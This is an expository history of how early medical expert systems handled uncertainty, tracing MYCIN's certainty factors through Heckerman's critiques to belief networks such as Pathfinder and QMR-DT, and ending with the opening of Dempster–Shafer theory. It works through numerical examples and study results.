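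Heckerman kept the formulas and replaced the definition. Shortliffe and Buchanan had listed properties that any sensible combination of evidence should have: for example, the order of the findings should not matter, and a CF of 0 should change nothing. Heckerman took these as his axioms, added that equal and opposite CFs should cancel, and made explicit the requirement that a finding should have the same force whatever else is already known. He then proved that any number with these properties must be a function of the likelihood ratio. One such function fits MYCIN's revised formula exactly. With L for the likelihood ratio, it is:

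CF = (L − 1) / L if L is 1 or more

CF = L − 1 if L is less than 1

*The Certainty-Factor Model*, a later review by Heckerman, combines two rules with certainty factors (CFs) of 0.5 and 0.9, which correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 10. Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratios to give 20, which converts back to a CF of (20 − 1)/20 = 0.95. MYCIN's formula gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The results match because, for supporting evidence, 1 − CF equals 1/L, where L is the likelihood ratio, so closing a share of the remaining gap to certainty is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

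Certainty factors of 0.7 and −0.5 correspond to likelihood ratios of 3.33 and 0.5. Their product is 1.67, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.4, the same value van Melle's formula gives. A prior probability of 0.4 rises to 0.53 whichever piece of evidence comes first. Van Melle's revision had made the formula equivalent to Bayes' theorem.

The new definition also removes the old one's hidden dependence on the prior. The hospital's test has a likelihood ratio of 21. Under the original definition, a positive result has a CF of 0.86 where 30% of such patients are ill, but only 0.375 where 3% are, although the test is equally good in both places. Under Heckerman's definition, the CF is 20/21, or 0.95, at both hospitals. An expert could state this number once, and a program could use it anywhere it had the local prior. Adams's complaint about ranking still stands, because a likelihood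 ratio, like a CF, describes a change in belief, and a change alone does not show which hypothesis is now the most probable.

According to Horvitz and Heckerman (1986), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, the MYCIN project collected its certainty factors (CFs) as statements of how strongly an expert believed a conclusion, but combined them as changes in belief. For example, a finding might have no bearing on a disease whose probability is 0.3. An expert asked for the probability of the disease given the finding would correctly say 0.3, but a program that used this number as a CF would treat the finding as support for the disease. Five such irrelevant findings would combine to a CF of 0.83.

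Horvitz and Heckerman found the same confusion in INTERNIST-1, a large program for internal medicine. Its experts rated the link between each finding and disease on a scale of 0 to 5, where 3 meant that the disease was the most common cause of the finding but not the overwhelming one. Such a rating describes how probable the disease is once the finding is known, but the program added the ratings together as though each measured how much a finding should change belief in the disease.

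### The assumption that remained

The formula for combining certainty factors agrees with Bayes' theorem only if the findings are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. MYCIN's builders had avoided Bayesian methods partly because they doubted such assumptions, but their own formula required a stronger one than the simple Bayesian programs had used. Those programs assumed that findings were independent within each disease. Certainty factors also require independence among patients without the disease, a group that mixes all the other diseases.

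Heckerman and Horvitz (1987) use three jars of jelly beans to show why a mixture causes trouble in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*. One jar holds one black bean and one white bean, another holds two white beans, and the third holds two black beans. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw beans without looking inside, replacing each one after you draw it.

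If the first bean is black, it rules out the all-white jar and makes the all-black jar more likely, but the probability of the mixed jar stays at one third. The rule "if the bean is black, it is the mixed jar" therefore needs a certainty factor of 0. But if you have already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that the jar is mixed, and the same rule needs a certainty factor of 1. Although the draws are independent for any given jar, they are not independent given only "not the mixed jar", because a white bean changes which of the other two jars is likely.

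This difficulty arises whenever three or more hypotheses are mutually exclusive, except in special cases. It does not arise for yes-or-no questions, but MYCIN had to choose among 120 organisms.

An expert can represent the jars correctly by writing a separate rule for each combination of an earlier and a current draw. If every jar held one more bean of each color, there would be more rules than draws. Heckerman concluded that the assumptions behind certainty factors rarely hold in practical applications.

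### Rules that cannot stand alone

The jars are one example of a wider problem, which is that MYCIN's rules lacked the modularity Clancey had at first assumed. Rules of logic are modular because they hold whatever else we know. If two lines are parallel, for example, no further fact will make them meet. Heckerman and Horvitz (1988), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, argue that builders of expert systems treated uncertain rules as modular too, though they seldom are. Adding an uncertain rule may make the numbers on the old rules wrong, even though the program will still run if the expert leaves them unchanged.

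Their best-known example comes from a story by Kim and Pearl, which Heckerman later put into CFs. Mr. Holmes is away from home when Dr. Watson, a neighbor fond of practical jokes, phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. Mrs. Gibbons, who is more reliable, reports the same. Holmes has three rules:

- if Watson calls, the alarm has sounded (0.5)
- if Gibbons calls, the alarm has sounded (0.9)
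- if the alarm has sounded, there has been a burglary (0.99)

The two calls give the alarm a CF of 0.95. Multiplying by 0.99 gives burglary a CF of 0.94, which seems reasonable. Then Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and turns on the radio. He needs two more rules:

- if the radio reports an earthquake, there has been one (0.9998)
- if there has been an earthquake, the alarm has sounded (0.95)

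The radio does report an earthquake. Holmes should now worry less about burglars, because the earthquake explains the alarm. In the rule system, however, the report raises the CF for the alarm having sounded from 0.95 to 0.997, and the burglary rule then raises the CF for burglary to almost 0.99. Even if nobody had phoned, the earthquake report alone would have given burglary a CF of 0.94, as much as both neighbors' calls together.

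Each of the five rules is sensible by itself, but the burglary rule applies regardless of which evidence led to the belief that the alarm sounded. A phone call is evidence that the alarm sounded, and so indirect evidence of whatever set it off, whereas an earthquake is a rival explanation for the alarm.

An expert might leave out the rule from earthquake to alarm, since systems like MYCIN reasoned mainly from effects to causes. The CF for burglary would then stay at 0.94 after the broadcast, when it should fall. Heckerman considers adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary, with a CF of −0.7. In the full set of rules this is too weak, and burglary still ends up at about 0.96. The new rule would also apply when nobody had phoned, although an earthquake is no reason to doubt a burglary if there is no alarm to explain. A more negative CF might give sensible results here, but an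 expert would have to work out what the other rules contributed before choosing it, and any change to those rules could make it wrong.

The remaining option is to write a rule for every combination of reports. For one phone call and one broadcast, Heckerman and Horvitz suggest a CF for burglary of 0.8 after the call alone, 0.1 after both, −0.01 after the broadcast alone and −0.05 after neither. If Holmes realizes that it is April 1 and his neighbor owes him a prank, the number of rules doubles. Each new clue of this kind doubles it again, whereas a belief network only has to record how the causes jointly affect the alarm.

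In the opposite case, a belief should weaken when the program learns where its evidence came from. Henrion gave an example in the year of the Chernobyl disaster. A listener hears on the radio that the accident may have killed several thousand people. The listener is doubtful at first, but becomes more confident as television and the newspapers carry the same report. A few days later, the listener learns that every report came from one unconfirmed telephone interview.

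Suppose three reports each have a CF of 0.6. Combining the first two gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, and adding the third gives 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.936. That would be right if the reports came from independent witnesses. If all three come from a single source, as when the hospital tests one contaminated sample three times, the CF should be no higher than about 0.6, but the formula still gives 0.936 because it uses only the three numbers.

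Shortliffe's advice to put dependent evidence into a single rule helps only when the expert can foresee the dependence. Nobody writing rules about news reports could know in advance which would share a source. Henrion wrote that none of the better-known schemes for uncertain reasoning at the time could distinguish independent sources from correlated ones.

### How weak rules add up

Counting evidence twice is especially dangerous when a program has many weak rules, as Yu wanted for meningitis. Mitch Model, who was considering CFs for a program that interpreted sonar signals, pointed out to MYCIN's builders how quickly the total approaches 1. If n rules each have a CF of c, the combined CF is:

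1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

| CF of each rule | 3 rules | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

Three rules that each support a conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.1 are enough to push it past MYCIN's cutoff of 0.2, and 20 such rules make the evidence look strong. MYCIN's builders considered adding a damping factor for fields where this buildup of weak evidence mattered, but never did. They reported that it never became a serious problem in infectious disease.

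Under Heckerman's interpretation, the growth is not wrong in itself. A CF of 0.1 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.11, and 20 independent findings of that strength have a combined ratio of 8.2. For a disease that affects 1 patient in 100, this raises the probability to about 8%. A user who read the combined CF of 0.88 as something like a probability would be badly misled. If the 20 findings were all signs of the same underlying fact, the correct combined ratio would still be 1.11 and the probability about 1.1%.

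### What the defenders could say

Adams thought MYCIN gave good advice despite these difficulties because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. He warned that the difficulties would be more serious in other fields. As Clancey observed, MYCIN also seldom used the combining formula. Together, these facts explain why the problems with order, chaining and double counting did little harm in MYCIN, but they don't justify the formula itself.

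Heckerman drew a similar conclusion from the test in which rounding the CFs hardly changed MYCIN's recommendations. He suggested that a careful treatment of uncertainty was perhaps not critical to the program's performance.

The builders argued on practical grounds that experts could supply one number for each rule but not two or more. This is a fair reply to anyone who wanted a full table of probabilities, but it does less to justify the way they defined certainty factors. A likelihood ratio also requires only one number per rule, and priors add only one per hypothesis.

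One number per rule is sometimes too few, however, because a false premise can also be evidence. Heckerman's example is a rule that extroverts are more likely to do social work (0.4). If a person's love of solo backpacking suggests that they are not an extrovert (−0.5), MYCIN's method gives no result for social work. With a second number in the rule, −0.4 for people who are not extroverts, the result for social work is −0.2.

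Certainty factors also required experts to judge how strongly a symptom pointed to a disease. Doctors generally find it easier to say how often a disease causes a symptom, and that figure is more stable. Judging the disease from the symptom depends on how common the disease is and what else could cause the symptom. Asking an expert for only one number does not save much effort if that number is the harder one to give.

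The most interesting defense came after most researchers had abandoned the model. Lucas (2001), in *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, argues that they had underrated it, because two devices in common use in belief networks appear to be reinventions of its combining formulas. One of these, the noisy-OR, gives the probability of an effect that has several independent causes. The University of Washington's *NOISY-OR*, a page of course notes, applies it to the burglar alarm. If an earthquake alone would set off the alarm with probability p₁, and a burglary alone with probability p₂, the two together do so with probability:

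p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

This is MYCIN's formula for two supporting rules. With probabilities of 0.2 for the earthquake and 0.95 for the burglary, it gives 0.96.

The noisy-OR uses the same formula, but works from causes to an effect, and assumes that each cause has its own separate chance of setting off the alarm. MYCIN applied the formula in the other direction, from several findings to a hypothesis that might explain them. Lucas's observation justifies the formula for the first use but does not remove the objections to the second, where an earthquake still raises the belief in a burglary.

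Heckerman and Shwe (1993) compared the two uses directly in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*. They tested three models on 20 difficult published cases in which an autopsy had established the diagnosis, using a medical knowledge base descended from INTERNIST-1 with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. The first model used the noisy-OR. The second judged each disease separately and combined the findings in a way equivalent to MYCIN's formula. The third, the simple Bayesian model, assumed that each patient had exactly one disease. All three started from the same probabilities, so any differences in their results came from their assumptions about independence.

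The first case had 51 positive findings and four disorders. The noisy-OR model assigned a probability above 0.5 to five diseases, the model equivalent to MYCIN's to 43 of the top 50, and the simple Bayesian model to none. The MYCIN-like model did not treat diseases that could explain the same finding as competing explanations, so it counted one symptom in full for every disease that might produce it. Heckerman and Shwe had expected overestimates but were surprised by their size.

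The noisy-OR model agreed best with the autopsies overall, but in three cases it ranked the true disease 74th, 116th and 212th. It also took up to three hours for a case that the other two models finished in under a second. Speed had been an advantage of CFs, and it mattered more on the computers of the 1970s.

Shortliffe, who had helped create the certainty factor model, also came to criticize it. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* (Heckerman and Shortliffe, 1992) describes the model's theoretical and practical limits and recommends belief networks as a promising way to build expert systems.

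## Belief networks: how probability became practical again

While the MYCIN project was still under way, Richard Duda, Peter Hart and their colleagues at SRI, a research institute in California, tried to keep probability in a rule-based program. They built PROSPECTOR to advise geologists on where to look for minerals. Each of its rules had two likelihood ratios instead of a certainty factor (CF), one for when the premise was true and one for when it was false. As a PROSPECTOR rule, the hospital's test for tuberculous meningitis would have a ratio of 21 for a positive result and 0.26 for a negative one. The program could then multiply the odds by the matching ratio, as Bayes' theorem requires, and count a false premise as evidence.

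PROSPECTOR's experts supplied a prior for every hypothesis and another for every premise, and these often contradicted each other. Suppose an expert gives a disease its correct prior of 0.3 but guesses that half of all patients will test positive, when only a quarter do. A positive result means a 90% chance of disease and a negative one 10%, so the guess implies a second, conflicting prior of 0.5. If a user is 40% sure that the test was positive, which is less than the 50% the expert expected, the probability of disease should fall below 0.3. Instead, weighting 0.9 by 40% and 0.1 by 60% raises it to 0.42.

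PROSPECTOR's builders corrected this by interpolating along two line segments that met at the expert's stated priors. In the example, this gives 0.26, a change in the right direction, but the contradictory numbers stay in the knowledge base. Shortliffe, in his foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), wrote that PROSPECTOR had departed far enough from probability theory to count as one more ad hoc scheme.

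### The graph and its tables

With a belief network, the expert supplies fewer numbers and this contradiction cannot arise. The network is a graph whose nodes are variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and arrows usually run from cause to effect. The arrows may not form a cycle. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Only variables without parents need a prior.

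The hospital's network has a single arrow, from disease to test, and three probabilities: 0.3 that a patient has the disease, 0.75 that an ill patient tests positive, and 0.036 that any other patient does. The proportion of patients who test positive, 0.25, can be calculated from these, so nobody has to guess it.

Heckerman lists several people who invented belief networks independently, beginning with Sewall Wright in 1921. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, did the most to bring them into AI in the 1980s.

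A small burglar alarm shows what the graph adds to a set of rules. Burglary and earthquake each have a probability of 0.01, neither affects the other, and either one is certain to set off the alarm. Nothing else does. Before any news, the four possible situations have these probabilities:

| | Earthquake | No earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| No burglary | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

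When the alarm sounds, it rules out the situation with neither cause. The probabilities of the other three situations add up to 0.0199, and those of the two with a burglary add up to 0.01, so the probability of burglary is 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.50. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the left column remains, and the probability of burglary is 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01, the same as before the alarm. Researchers call this explaining away, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm, which is then no longer a reason to suspect a burglary.

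The story of Mr. Holmes, whose neighbors phone to say that his alarm is sounding, needs six variables. Heckerman gives them these tables:

| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 0.96 with both, 0.95 with burglary only, 0.2 with earthquake only, 0.01 with neither |
| Radio report | earthquake | 0.9 with an earthquake, 0.0002 without |
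| Watson's call | alarm | 0.8 with an alarm, 0.4 without |
| Gibbons's call | alarm | 0.4 with an alarm, 0.04 without |

Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. With initials for the variables (n is the radio news), the joint distribution is:

P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) P(b) P(a|e, b) P(n|e) P(w|a) P(g|a)

The tables hold 12 numbers. An expert giving the joint distribution directly would need 63, one for each of the 64 combinations except the last, which follows from the others. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. If twenty yes-or-no variables have at most three parents each, 160 numbers are enough, while the full joint distribution needs more than a million.

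A belief network needs fewer probabilities because the expert leaves out some of the possible arrows. For example, there is no arrow from burglary to Watson's call, because once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, a burglary makes no difference to whether Watson phones. MYCIN's combining formula imposed independence assumptions on every expert. A belief network shows its assumptions, so an expert who disagrees with one can draw the missing arrow and fill in a larger table.

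### Computing an answer

A program could answer any question by adding up entries of the joint distribution, as in the small alarm example, but forty yes-or-no variables have about a trillion combinations. Pearl's method avoids listing them by passing messages along the arrows in both directions. A message from a cause to its effect gives the probability of each value of the cause, given the evidence on the cause's side of the graph. A message from the effect back to the cause gives the probability of the evidence on the effect's side for each value of the cause.

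Suppose both neighbors have phoned Holmes. Watson's call sends the alarm node the pair 0.8 and 0.4, the probabilities of the call with and without an alarm. Gibbons's call sends 0.4 and 0.04. The alarm node multiplies these to get 0.32 and 0.016. It then averages the two products, using its own table and the message from the earthquake node, and sends the burglary node the probability of the two calls with a burglary, 0.305, and without one, 0.019. The likelihood ratio is 16, so the probability of a burglary rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0016.

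In Heckerman's interpretation of certainty factors (CFs), a likelihood ratio of 16 corresponds to a CF of 0.94, which is what the rules in the previous section gave for burglary after the two calls. The rules had therefore measured the change in belief correctly, but a user who read 0.94 as the probability of burglary would have overestimated it by a factor of almost 600.

The two methods treat the radio report differently. In the network, the report alone raises the probability of an earthquake to about 0.57, and the earthquake node passes this to the alarm node. An alarm without a burglary is now more likely, so the likelihood ratio that the alarm node sends to the burglary node drops from 16 to about 5.9, and the probability of a burglary falls to about 0.0006. In the rule system, the same report raised the CF for burglary to almost 0.99. If nobody has phoned, the alarm node has no evidence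 from below to pass on, and the report leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.0001. Keeping messages from causes separate from messages from effects prevents one cause's support for the alarm from becoming support for another cause.

The method is exact, and its computation grows only in proportion to the size of the network and its tables, as long as no two variables are connected by more than one path. Many real problems don't meet this condition. For example, smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and bronchitis, either of which can make a patient breathless. A message from breathlessness therefore reaches smoking by two paths, and a program that treated them as separate evidence would count the symptom twice, the same error that occurred with certainty factors.

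Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a general solution in 1988. Their method links any two parents of the same variable, drops the direction of the arrows, and adds links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. It then gathers the linked variables into overlapping groups, arranges the groups in a tree, and passes messages between groups instead of between single variables. In the smoking example, one group holds smoking, cancer and bronchitis, and the other holds cancer, bronchitis and breathlessness. The message between them covers all four combinations of cancer and bronchitis, so nothing is counted twice. But a group's table doubles in size with every yes-or-no variable added, and a densely connected network can force dozens of variables into one group.

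Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that there is probably no fast method for calculating exact probabilities in every belief network. His proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a belief network. The puzzle asks whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each variable becomes a node with a 0.5 probability of being true, each condition becomes a node that is true if the condition holds, and a final node is true only if all the conditions hold. The final node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast exact method for every belief network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The result is about the worst case, so builders could still look for networks with a convenient structure or accept approximate answers.

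### Pathfinder

The first large test of these ideas began with Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists identify diseases from slices of lymph node under the microscope. Pathfinder did not use these ideas at first. Its builders, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, cite a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992). In that study, specialists had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases up to 65% of the time.

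Work on Pathfinder started in 1983 with plain logical rules, but the expert, Bharat Nathwani, found that these produced too many irrelevant questions. The group then tried Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival to probability, which satisfied Nathwani. Probability was low on the group's list of methods to try, but they could reuse the numbers they had collected in the simple Bayesian model from earlier diagnostic programs. They switched to that model without telling Nathwani, and after a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

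Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, put the anecdote to a formal test. The program covered 51 diseases at the time, and three methods calculated their results from the same expert probabilities:

- the simple Bayesian model
- an "odds-likelihood" method, which combines evidence on the same assumptions as MYCIN's revised formula and then rescales the results to add up to 1
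- the earlier method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, which Heckerman called "naive"

Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from Nathwani's referral library, with no diagnosis repeated, and a trainee pathologist recorded what she saw on the slides. Nathwani read her findings and wrote down his own probabilities. He then saw the output of the three methods in random order, rated each from 0 to 10 by how well it matched his beliefs, and revised his probabilities if he wished.

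Heckerman also measured how much harm the methods' mistakes would do. Nathwani had stated how bad it would be to have each disease and receive each possible diagnosis, in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease costs the patient some unnecessary antibiotics. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection, by contrast, can cut the chance of a cure from 90% to under 20%. Heckerman compared each method's top diagnosis with the best choice according to Nathwani's revised probabilities. After he dropped two cases, the results were:

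| Method | Nathwani's average rating | Best diagnosis chosen, out of 24 | Average harm from wrong choices (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The naive method exposed patients to roughly an extra 1% chance of death. This refuted a claim Heckerman had heard at three successive workshops, that the choice of method hardly affects a large system. The result is only weak evidence about Dempster–Shafer theory, because the group were novices when they devised the method, which could not count a finding as evidence against a disease.

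The comparison most relevant to certainty factors, between simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method, was closer. Nathwani preferred simple Bayes, at a significance level of 0.07, but the two did equally well for patients. The odds-likelihood method tended to spread its probabilities too widely. For example, if three equally likely diseases produce a certain kind of finding with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, simple Bayes gives the first disease 99.7% after twenty such findings. The odds-likelihood method compares each disease with the average of the other two, so it treats every finding as support for both the first and the second, and after rescaling gives them about 51% and 49%. In five of the 24 cases, however, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood method's more cautious result. Heckerman suspected that both methods had counted related findings twice in those cases, and that the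 odds-likelihood method's wider spread had happened to offset part of the error.

The standard in this study was also one expert's opinion. Nathwani formed it from the same list of findings, and the probabilities in the program were his too. The study therefore shows which method best reproduced his judgment, not which was right most often.

None of the three methods represented dependence between findings, except where the group had merged closely related findings into one. In some lymph-node diseases, for example, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that the channels between them are damaged. Heckerman and Nathwani tried and failed to draw a belief network for the whole field until Heckerman devised the similarity network. In this method, the expert takes two easily confused diseases at a time and draws a small graph of the features that distinguish them,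 and a program then merges the small graphs into a large one. According to Heckerman, the whole graph took about 40 hours. A second technique let Nathwani give one probability for a group of diseases that a feature did not distinguish, which reduced the number of probabilities he had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000.

Heckerman thought the gain in accuracy was well worth the effort, and in a formal evaluation the new version was at least as accurate as Nathwani himself. A commercial version, Intellipath, came out in 1988, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992.

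### Rebuilding INTERNIST

Pathfinder could assume that each piece of tissue showed a single disease, but a program for internal medicine has to allow for several, because an elderly patient may well have more than one. The Stanford group took on this problem by rebuilding QMR (Quick Medical Reference), the successor to INTERNIST-1, as a belief network. QMR's knowledge base had taken more than 25 person-years to build. The new version, QMR-DT, had two layers, with diseases above and findings below. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (1990) gives its size as 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows.

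The average finding in QMR had about ten possible causes. A full probability table for ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 rows, far too many for a doctor to estimate. The noisy-OR assumes that each disease can produce the finding independently, with its own probability, so it needs only ten numbers and one more for causes outside the model. In *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1990) converted QMR's five-point ratings of how often each disease causes each finding into probabilities, and used national hospital-discharge statistics to estimate how common each disease was. To keep the network manageable, they also assumed that no disease makes another more likely, although many do.

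Even so, exact answers were often impractical to compute. In *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, Heckerman (1989) presented a faster method, but the computation grew so quickly with the number of positive findings that it was efficient only up to about 15. Difficult published cases had 18 to 51. For these cases, Heckerman and Shwe used sampling, in which the program generates imaginary patients with different combinations of diseases and gives more weight to those whose diseases better account for the findings. They needed 70,000 to 100,000 samples per case.

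Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991), in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, compared the rebuilt program with the original by how high each ranked the correct disease in 23 teaching cases new to both. Heckerman had expected that the probabilistic version might do significantly better. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (1996), a later paper from the same line of work, describes the two programs' performance as comparable.

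Every test case had a single disease, so the test could reveal little of the network's main advantage, which was weighing diseases against each other as explanations for a finding. Rankings also don't measure whether probabilities are calibrated, and QMR's scores were not probabilities at all. Still, the rebuilt system matched 25 person-years of hand-tuned scoring but did not surpass it. Its practical benefit was that the assumptions were now explicit, so researchers could change them one at a time and measure the effect.

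### Why researchers returned to probability

The participants' own accounts suggest that no single argument settled the matter. Heckerman and colleagues recall that the unexpected success of simple Bayes in Pathfinder led them to spend two years studying how the rival methods related to probability. Heckerman's work on certainty factors was part of this. Benjamin Grosof found that the special case of Dempster–Shafer theory used in Pathfinder amounted, like certainty factors, to multiplying likelihood ratios, and Heckerman and Randolph Miller found the same for QMR's scoring. Both methods also relied on the independence assumptions that had put researchers off simple Bayes. These findings removed the main reason for preferring the rival methods, though they did not make probability any easier to use.

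The new algorithms made it possible to compute with networks that represented dependence faithfully. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, calls Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method the most significant development in the handling of uncertainty since MYCIN.

Experts also found it easier to give the numbers a belief network needs. Pathfinder's group first asked Nathwani for two figures per link, how strongly a feature suggested a disease and how often the disease produced the feature. They initially ignored the second, but Heckerman reports that Nathwani kept insisting it was much more reliable. Nathwani also found likelihood ratios much harder to judge than these frequencies. A belief network can store the frequencies and use Bayes' theorem to reason back from features to diseases.

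Decision theory gave Pathfinder a principled way to choose its next question. MYCIN's CFs had mixed likelihood with danger, but Pathfinder kept probabilities in one table and the harm of each misdiagnosis in another. It could then calculate the value of a further observation as the average improvement in the outcome from seeing the result before choosing a diagnosis, minus the cost of obtaining it. But the builders did not let Pathfinder recommend a diagnosis, because its choice changed with the patient's preferences. If mononucleosis has a probability of 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease 0.1, one patient may want treatment now and another may prefer to wait.

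Part of the case for probability was philosophical. Peter Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that objections to probability in AI rested on misunderstandings, above all the idea that a probability must be a measured frequency. If it is instead a reasonable degree of belief given some evidence, an expert can estimate one without frequency data. Heckerman and colleagues credit older arguments of this kind, such as Ramsey and de Finetti's proof that anyone whose beliefs violate the rules of probability would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This proof shows that beliefs should be consistent with each other, but consistent beliefs can still be poorly calibrated.

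Starting in 1985, an annual workshop on uncertainty in AI brought the camps together. At the first meeting, in Los Angeles, Heckerman presented his reinterpretation of certainty factors, Grosof presented his equivalence result, and Glenn Shafer, co-founder of Dempster–Shafer theory, defended the rival view. The workshop grew into a conference with its own research community, which gave critics of the older methods a regular place to publish.

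Data mattered more as time went on. An expert's probability can serve as a starting point that later cases correct. Wyatt notes that if experts give a range, its width implies a sample size. Suppose an expert's estimate of 0.75 is worth about 20 patients, or 15 out of 20, and the hospital then records the finding in 24 of 40 new patients. The combined estimate is 39 out of 60, or 0.65. The implied sample size reflects how confident the expert was in the first estimate. Certainty factors could not express this second-order uncertainty and had no comparable way to learn from cases. But Pathfinder's 14,000 probabilities came almost entirely from one expert's judgment, so learning from data does not explain the early successes.

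Shortliffe writes in his foreword that most of the new work on belief networks had bothered him because nobody had used it to build a large and effective program. Pathfinder convinced him, and in 1992 he and Heckerman recommended belief networks over the model he had invented. He was not a neutral judge, since Heckerman had done the work in his laboratory, but he was also conceding a point against his own best-known idea. Most accounts of this period also come from people who built probabilistic systems.

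Commercial developers were slower to adopt belief networks. Teknowledge's M.1 and Texas Instruments' Personal Consultant, two 1980s tools modeled on EMYCIN, let companies attach certainty factors to their own rules. In 1992 Heckerman and colleagues still described the certainty-factor model as the most popular way to manage uncertainty in rule-based systems. A company whose rules already worked had little reason to rebuild them as a network.

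### Diseases missing from the network

A belief network corrects how a program divides belief among its hypotheses, but the builder still supplies the list of hypotheses. In one demonstration, a user tells Pathfinder that follicles fill more than 90% of the tissue, that they lie back to back and show a marked polarity, and that a certain cell type is prominent. Only one disease on the list, the early phase of AIDS, is consistent with all four observations, so Pathfinder assigns it all the belief. It would give the same result if the patient had an unlisted disease with the same appearance. Pathfinder's builders assumed that their list was complete, which they thought reasonable because it contained more than 60 diseases.

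In the two cases that Heckerman dropped from his comparison, both simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method gave every disease a probability of zero, and Nathwani also found the recorded findings confusing. The correct diseases may have been missing from the program's list, or the findings may have been recorded wrongly. All the probabilities can reach zero only if the expert has declared some findings impossible for some diseases. If the expert had instead given those findings a probability of one in a million, the program would have rescaled the tiny probabilities and ranked one disease as the most likely.

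QMR-DT allowed for the unknown more explicitly. Each finding had a "leak" probability, which *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999) defines as the chance that the finding has a cause outside the diseases in the model. The program therefore does not have to attribute a stray symptom to a listed disease. The leak works less well when a whole disease is missing from the model, because it treats the outside causes of each symptom as independent. Suppose a patient has five findings, each with a leak probability of 0.01. The chance that all five come from leaks is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Now suppose a very rare listed disease has a prior of 0.00002 and produces each finding in only one patient in five. The joint probability of that disease and all five findings is 0.00002 × 0.2⁵, which is 64 times higher. The program would give this poor match a probability of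 about 98%, even if the true cause were an unlisted disease that always produces all five.

Middleton and colleagues received 62 teaching cases but discarded 15 because QMR had no entry for the diagnosis and six more because INTERNIST-1, the source of the network, had none. This was sensible for comparing two scoring methods, but it removed a third of the cases, the ones that could have shown how confident the programs would be when the correct diagnosis was not on their list.

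The builder of a fixed network must list every possibility in advance, which Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992) saw as a basic limit. In *From knowledge bases to decision models*, they proposed storing general knowledge, such as how often a bearing fault makes an aircraft engine smoke, and having a program assemble a new network for each case. The builder no longer has to draw one enormous graph, but the program can still include only the faults that someone has entered.

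## Telling ignorance apart from even odds: belief functions and their rivals

A belief network needs a number in every cell of its tables, even where the expert has no idea what the number should be. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has examined a second coin. Most people would give both coins a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss. A program that stores only the 0.5 has no record that the first estimate rests on 1,000 tosses and the second on no data.

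Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes ignorance from even odds. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Shafer recalls that hardly anyone else took it up until three papers at a 1981 AI conference in Vancouver recommended it.

### Belief in sets of answers

The theory starts from a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. It divides a total belief of 1 among sets of these answers, and the share that goes to a set is its mass. In *Theory of belief functions*, Denœux explains mass as the probability of knowing only that the answer lies in that set. In his example, the suspects in a murder are Peter, John and Mary. A witness reports seeing a man walk away, but is drunk 20% of the time. "Peter or John" therefore gets a mass of 0.8, and the full list gets 0.2. The testimony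 gives no basis for splitting the 0.8 between the two men, and the 0.2 is not evidence against Mary.

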